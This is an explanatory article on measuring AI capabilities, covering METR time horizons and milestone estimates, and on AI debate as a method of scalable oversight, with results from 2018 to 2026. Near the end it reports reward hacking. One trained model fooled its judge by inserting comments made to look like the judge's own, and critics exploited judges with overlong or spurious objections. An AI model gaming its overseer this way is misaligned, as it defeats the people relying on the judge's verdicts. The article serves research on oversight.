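One of the best-known current measures does not depend on rare successes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test.

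METR has since added longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models were rapidly improving at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that those skills were getting harder to measure. The update also included work that is hard to grade automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

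Equal increases in time horizon may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. A time horizon is also a poor guide to whether a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of completing a much harder task, because estimating that chance would mean extending the curve far beyond the results used to draw it.

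Milestones remain useful for tracking partial progress, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still recommends them for this. The method also works when a task needs every step. For example, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the chance of completing a very long disk-moving puzzle from success rates on a random sample of single moves.

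Even an accurate solve rate measures only how likely an agent is to succeed in a single attempt. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding test in which agents must pass every step, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its attempts but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four attempts.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, examined what this means for one of DeepMind's original results. Two early Gemini models had both failed all ten runs at each of a task's four milestones, and Phuong and colleagues had put the chance of completing the task in one attempt below one in 2,700. But a model with an 8.8% success rate at each step would still fail 40 times in a row 2.5% of the time. At that rate, an agent that has to start again after every failure could make 185 attempts at individual steps before its chance of finishing the task passed 1%, while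 an agent that keeps its progress could make only ten. These limits assume that an agent does no better from situations it reaches itself than from the testers' prepared starting points, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite the results of Højmark and colleagues as a reason to doubt that.

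## What did his experiments on AI debate show?

Developers train AI models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers, which stops working once the answers are too hard for people to check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI agents argue over the answer while a person decides which one won. In their example, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. Bali sounds better until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport, because each agent has a reason to raise whatever the other leaves out.

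The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater trained to win would do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues gave the example of counting the prime numbers below a billion, which the judge could not do alone. One debater gives the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, so the opponent names that half and the first debater splits it again. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Few real arguments divide so neatly, and the three authors said that only experiments could show whether debate works with people.

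### Information gaps and reasoning gaps

Researchers usually compare debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge answers without hearing any arguments. In the other, called consultancy, a single model argues for an answer assigned at random, and the judge can often question it. Consultancy is easy to beat because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer.

Debate has done best where there is an information gap, with debaters able to see something the judge can't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software verified the quotations. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% alone. For human judges the figures were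 88%, 78% and 60%.

Khan and colleagues also measured how persuasive each debater was, using Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the predicted chance that the judge sides with the first is 1/(1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. The ratings depend only on who wins, so developers can calculate them, and train debaters to raise them, without knowing the right answers. Such training would be dangerous if persuasive debaters misled judges, but in these experiments judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did.

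An information gap may make debate look better than it is, since a genuine quotation gives the judge a fact it lacked. In a reasoning gap, the judge sees the whole question but is worse than the debaters at working out the answer, which is closer to the problem of supervising a very capable AI. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of gap, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. On text questions with no hidden article, debate still beat consultancy, but only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5, did significantly better with debate than alone. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, while the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when judging copies of itself.

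### The 2024 maths experiments

In August 2024, Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa ran their own test of a reasoning gap. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and generated a wrong answer with a false proof for each, giving the judge two answers to choose between. Four models acted as judges and seven as debaters. Each judge answered alone, after consultancy, and after a debate in which each side spoke once. The researchers calculated Elo ratings from a round-robin tournament between the debaters.

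Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge alone. Judges were no more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The three researchers concluded that they had basically replicated the results of Kenton and colleagues, and that the benefit of persuasive debaters does not carry over from information gaps to reasoning gaps. Even for information gaps, the evidence was mixed. They noted that a 2023 experiment at Anthropic, which used reinforcement learning to make debaters more persuasive, found no gain in judges' accuracy.

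The design limited how much debate could help. GPT-4o, one of the judges, was a stronger model than most of the debaters, so in those pairings the judge was the better reasoner, the reverse of the situation debate is meant for. Each debater also spoke only once, which left little room to refute a lie, although Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference between one round and three. More importantly, the models weren't trained to debate. Irving and colleagues' argument is about debaters that have practised against each other until neither can do better, so an experiment with untrained models can't settle whether it is right.

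### Did the judges favour similar models?

The post also reported some evidence of self-preference, the bias Panickssery had studied earlier that year. The GPT-3.5 judge sided most often with GPT-3.5, and the Llama 2 7B judge with the larger Llama 2 13B. The table ranks the debaters by each judge's verdicts, with 1 as the most persuasive.

| Debater | Llama 2 7B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
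|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Only GPT-3.5 ranked itself first. GPT-4o also ranked GPT-3.5 first and put itself fifth. But a model can favour itself without ranking itself first, so it is fairer to compare its ranking of itself with the other judges' rankings of it. No other judge ranked GPT-4o higher than it ranked itself. Llama 2 7B ranked itself third, while the others ranked it sixth or seventh. Llama 3 8B was the exception, ranking itself fifth while both GPT judges ranked it third.

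The rankings therefore fit mild self-preference, but they are weak evidence for it. There were only four judges, and a ranking does not show whether neighbouring debaters were nearly tied. Similar models may also find the same arguments convincing, or miss the same mistakes, without any bias towards their own writing. Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern a month earlier, when Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities suggested, and they cited Panickssery's paper as a possible explanation.

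The table also suggests that persuasiveness did not predict accuracy because a high rating in this tournament was not a sign of better reasoning. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, came first or second with three of the four judges, while GPT-4o was in the bottom three with all of them.

### A benchmark for oversight

Panickssery started and advised the project that led to the 2025 benchmark paper, and ran exploratory experiments on GSM8K. Pallavi Sudhir broadened the project's goal to building a benchmark and designed the measures, and Kaunismaa ran the main experiments. According to the paper, SPAR connected the collaborators, which suggests that Panickssery was the mentor in that programme.

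Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argued that judge accuracy, the usual measure, is the wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to GSM8K questions more than 90% of the time, so a judge that simply believed it would be very accurate but provide no oversight. They argued that safety evaluations should instead measure whether an AI gains more by telling the truth than by lying.

To measure this, they run each question twice, with the AI arguing for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. The agent score difference is log *p*(true) − log *p*(false), where each *p* is the probability the judge gives to the answer the AI is arguing for in that run. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, so the difference is zero.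 The measure assumes that a model told to lie behaves much as a dishonest model would.

For the experiments, they replaced the logarithms with a version based on the Brier score, which avoids infinite values and runs from −2 to 2. They introduced a new kind of gap between debaters and judge by giving some debaters a calculator that the judge did not have. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without the calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without it. GPT-4o mini was the judge on 100 GSM8K questions.

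| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 |
| Judge alone | 1.235 |
| One argument for one side | 1.229 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 |

Debate raised the judge's average probability for the right answer from about 81% to about 85%, a small advantage over the judge alone, though Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues wrote that debate "significantly outperforms" the alternatives. These percentages come from the Brier version of the score, which equals 4*p* − 2 when both debaters speak at the same time, where *p* is that average probability. The same formula applies to the judge alone. With one judge and 100 questions, the gain is compatible with the 2024 finding that debate does not consistently help. The scores combine debaters with and without the calculator, so they do not show whether it made any difference.

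Consultancy did far worse than a single one-sided argument, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggested that conversation makes the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may also have contributed. The consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. The models giving a single argument had the debaters' prompt, with instructions to look for a plausible reading of the question that would make their answer right.

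The 2025 paper also reported that more persuasive debaters gave a stronger incentive for honesty, again unlike the 2024 post. But the post measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which come from contests between different debaters, while the paper calculated it from the same judge probabilities as the agent score difference. The paper's persuasiveness measure is therefore not independent of the agent score difference. The trend also covers only five debaters, so it is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

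### Evidence from 2026

Later work helps explain why debate sometimes fails when the judge is weaker at reasoning than the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model wrote a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over a version with no critic for three of five pairs of models, and made no difference for the other two. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

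In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of testing it. One of these judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, had checked the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of them with one. This pattern could explain the weak results of 2024, when many of the debaters were no better at maths than the judges. However, a critic who is free to agree is more like a second opinion than an opponent, and Elasky and colleagues caution that their explanation may not apply to debates with assigned sides.

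People may benefit more from debate than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while consultancy made no significant difference. The initial accuracy was low because the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken view of the topic, and the final accuracy was only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. This is a problem for experiments like Panickssery's, which use weak models to stand in for human judges.

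Other researchers have begun to test debate as a training method, which was its original purpose. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems, using a weaker judge's verdicts as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost all its answers, and its accuracy was falling. When a critic was trained alongside it, the model's accuracy peaked slightly higher (74.7% compared with 72.6%) and then held steady. With training on the true answers, accuracy reached 77.3%.

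The critic could also fool the judge. It won almost every debate by writing very long criticisms until Kenton and colleagues limited their length. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the contest itself. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by generating many answers and criticisms and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic made the judge harder to fool on coding problems and formal proofs, but selecting the most effective criticisms brought no further measurable gain. The main tests covered only 28 questions, so they could have missed a small effect. All these training experiments used problems with checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find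 it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones when no such answer exists.
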